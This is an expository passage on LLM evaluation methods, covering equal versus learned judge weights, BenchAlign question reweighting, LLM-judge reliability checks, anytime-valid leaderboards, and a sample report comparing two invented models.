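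Xu and colleagues warn that when judges are weighted equally, more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong". In their simulations, the equal-weight intervals missed the true ratings more often as the data grew. Equal weights would still have produced the right order with enough data, though, because all the simulated judges shared one order of the models and compared pairs drawn at random. Weights matter more for the order when weak and strong judges compare different pairs.

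Learning a weight for each judge also takes data. When the number of comparisons was small and fixed, spreading them over more judges could make the ranking worse. The model assumes that judges make errors independently, so it can limit the effect of careless judges but can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. If eight of ten judges favour long answers, the combined ranking will reward length, and a judge that ignores length will appear unreliable and get less weight.

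### Reweighting the questions

Another approach keeps a benchmark's answer key and changes how much each question counts. In Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, the aim is to make ordinary test questions reproduce a preference ranking. Their method, BenchAlign, learns a weight for every question, and a model's score is the sum of the weights of the questions it answers correctly. Training goes through pairs of models whose preferred order is known and reduces the penalty

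log(1 + e^(−(preferred model's score − other model's score))).

Suppose two models each answer a different one of two questions correctly, so they tie when the questions count equally. If the model that got the first question right ranks higher in the target ranking, the first question gains weight and the second loses weight.

The data covered 4,364 open models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. Reward models, rather than people, scored the open models' answers to a sixth benchmark, and those scores supplied the target rankings. Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from 3,852 smaller models and tested them on 142 models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The table shows Spearman's ρ with each target for the larger models.

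| Target (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

BenchAlign did much better than equal weights on three of the targets. On the second helpfulness target it was hardly better than one well-chosen task, and on verbosity it failed. The researchers conclude that reweighting can help only if the benchmark already correlates with the target. The two helpfulness results also show how much the outcome depends on the choice of reward model.

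The main objection to BenchAlign is that it inherits any fault in its target ranking. If that ranking rewards flattery, the new weights will favour the kinds of model that flatter, and the result will still look like an objective test with an answer key. Gutierrez and colleagues concede that the method needs a reliable target ranking, and that anyone who has one may not need a new benchmark. In practice, BenchAlign is useful for ranking new models without collecting new preferences, as long as the relationship between benchmark results and preferences stays the same.

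The weights are also hard to justify to a reader. Some are negative, so a model gains by answering those questions wrongly. In one demonstration, the target was a ranking by physics scores. The questions with the largest weights, positive or negative, included a story about a missing gradebook and a request for a rap, while several geometry problems had weights near zero. Such weights may predict a ranking without explaining it, and a developer who knew them could exploit them.

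BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to reach its best results. It did nearly as well with some groups of about 20 models, but the researchers found those groups by trying many and had no way to pick them in advance.

### Checking the judge before using it

Neither method shows whether a particular judge deserves trust. *Reliability without Validity* tests this for 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgements collected in March and April 2026. It ranks the judges by how well their verdicts match the labels, and does not rank the models whose answers they read.

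| Benchmark | What the label records | Pairs | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer the data set marks as better | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

The paper attributes the gaps to chance agreement, which κ removes. That explains the gaps on JudgeBench and RewardBench, where a coin toss would be right half the time, but not most of the gap on MT-Bench. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of agreeing, raw agreement of 85% gives a κ of about 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48, which corresponds to agreement of about 65%. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, while κ apparently includes them, so the treatment of ties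 probably matters more here than chance does. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should also say how they handled ties.

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' κ values on MT-Bench are so close together that small differences can change a judge's rank, but Llama's low rank on JudgeBench reflects a real weakness, since it picked the correct answer in only 66% of pairs. Its fairly good match with experts' preferences was therefore a poor guide to whether it could spot a correct answer. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

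A judge can also be consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The paper recommends five steps before using a judge:

1. Report κ, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
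2. Show every pair in both orders. Report position bias, the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the answer in the first position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero with caching off, so that the provider can't return a stored verdict.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

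With 500 pairs from each of two benchmarks, both orders and three runs, the protocol takes 6,000 judgements. The limit in the last step is lenient, since a judge that favoured one position by 59% to 41% would pass. The protocol also has no test for length or tone. All 21 judges showed almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length, but the study used a single prompt template. Feuer et al. and Tripathi et al. found large effects when they rewrote answers, so a developer should add a test of that kind. The judges' reasoning was also switched off or limited where possible, and the results may differ with full reasoning.

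### Looking at a leaderboard again and again

Leaderboard operators usually check the results after every new run and announce a leader when the gap seems large enough. But an ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% false-positive rate only if it is run once. If two models are equally good and someone tests them after each of 20 equal batches of data, the chance of declaring a false winner at some point is about 25%.

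*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard whose error guarantee holds however often people check it. For each claim that one model has a higher expected score than another, the method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the claim at each run of the benchmark. If the claim is false, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

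Ten models give 90 possible claims that one model is better than another, since each pair can go either way. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, the method raises the threshold for accepting a claim, to as much as 1,800 when the evidence for the other claims is weak. It also fixes the bet on each question, or each group of linked questions such as a dialogue, in proportion to its share of the benchmark. Otherwise, larger bets on the questions a model is good at could make it appear to lead on average when it doesn't.

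Gao and colleagues ran ten open models 20 times on GSM8K. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking from that run alone differed from the ranking over all 20, but only in the order of the same three closely matched models. The ranking method they tested settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs, while the next fastest method with the same guarantee took six runs to settle as many. Even after 20 runs, the faster method had not ranked the three close models against each other. Each would be reported as "5th to 7th", because the method had certified four models above them and three below. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, the two models with the highest averages also remained unranked against each other.

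The guarantee covers only random variation between runs on one fixed set of questions. On GSM8K, the method certified Granite-4.1-8B above Phi-4 with a lead of 0.71 percentage points. If the two models differed on 5% of the 1,319 questions, that lead would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points for new questions of the same kind, so a ranking that is correct on this benchmark might not hold on another. An operator can require a minimum lead, and with a minimum of 1 point the method no longer certifies Granite above Phi-4.

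The runs must also be independent, which cached replies would prevent. If an LLM judge supplies the scores, the guarantee applies to those scores, including any bias in them. Adding questions changes what the benchmark measures, so the totals are reset to 1 and the new version gets only part of the allowed error.

### A report on two models

None of these remedies settles whether passing tests matters more than pleasing readers. An evaluator can publish the results separately and leave that choice to the people using them. For example, a company might want to know which of two invented models, Alder and Birch, is better.

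| Method | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes, 1,200 direct comparisons | Alder ahead by 31 rating points | 12 to 51 |
| The same votes, adjusted for length | Alder ahead by 9 rating points | Birch by 14 to Alder by 32 |
| LLM judge, 500 prompts in both orders | Alder wins 53%, with ties as half | 49% to 57% |
| Unit tests, 500 coding tasks | Birch ahead by 5.0 percentage points (71% to 66%) | 1.6 to 8.4 |
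| The same tasks, second prompt format | Birch ahead by 4.0 percentage points | 0.7 to 7.3 |

The report would also list the settings:

- Models: the dated version of each, default reasoning effort, and a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. Each model had one attempt at each coding task.
- Votes: collected from 2 to 20 November 2026, with the models' names hidden and no "both are bad" or tie button. Alder's answer was longer in 900 of the 1,200 comparisons.
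- Judge: the version dated 14 September 2026, temperature zero, with the full prompt published. On a sample of the human comparisons its κ was 0.42, its position bias was 0.03, and three runs gave the same overall winner.
- Tests: the version of the harness, both prompt formats, and the number of replies it couldn't read.

The length-adjusted row comes from style control with length as its only feature. Alder won 520 of the 900 votes in which its answer was longer and 134 of the 300 in which it was shorter. We estimate from these votes that Alder would win about 51% if the answers were equally long, which is too close to 50% to show which model is better. The LLM judge's result is compatible with both the voters' result and a tie, so it doesn't settle the question either.

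Below the table, the report would state the conclusions that the results support: "Birch passes more of these coding tasks under both prompt formats. Voters prefer Alder's answers as written, but the votes don't show a preference at equal length." A company that wants working code has a reason to choose Birch, while one that will show customers the answers unedited has a reason to choose Alder, unless it plans to set a word limit.

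A leaderboard that averaged each model's vote share with its test score would rank Alder above Birch, 60.3 to 58.3. If votes counted for a third of the total instead of half, the same results would put Birch ahead, 62.5 to 62.2.
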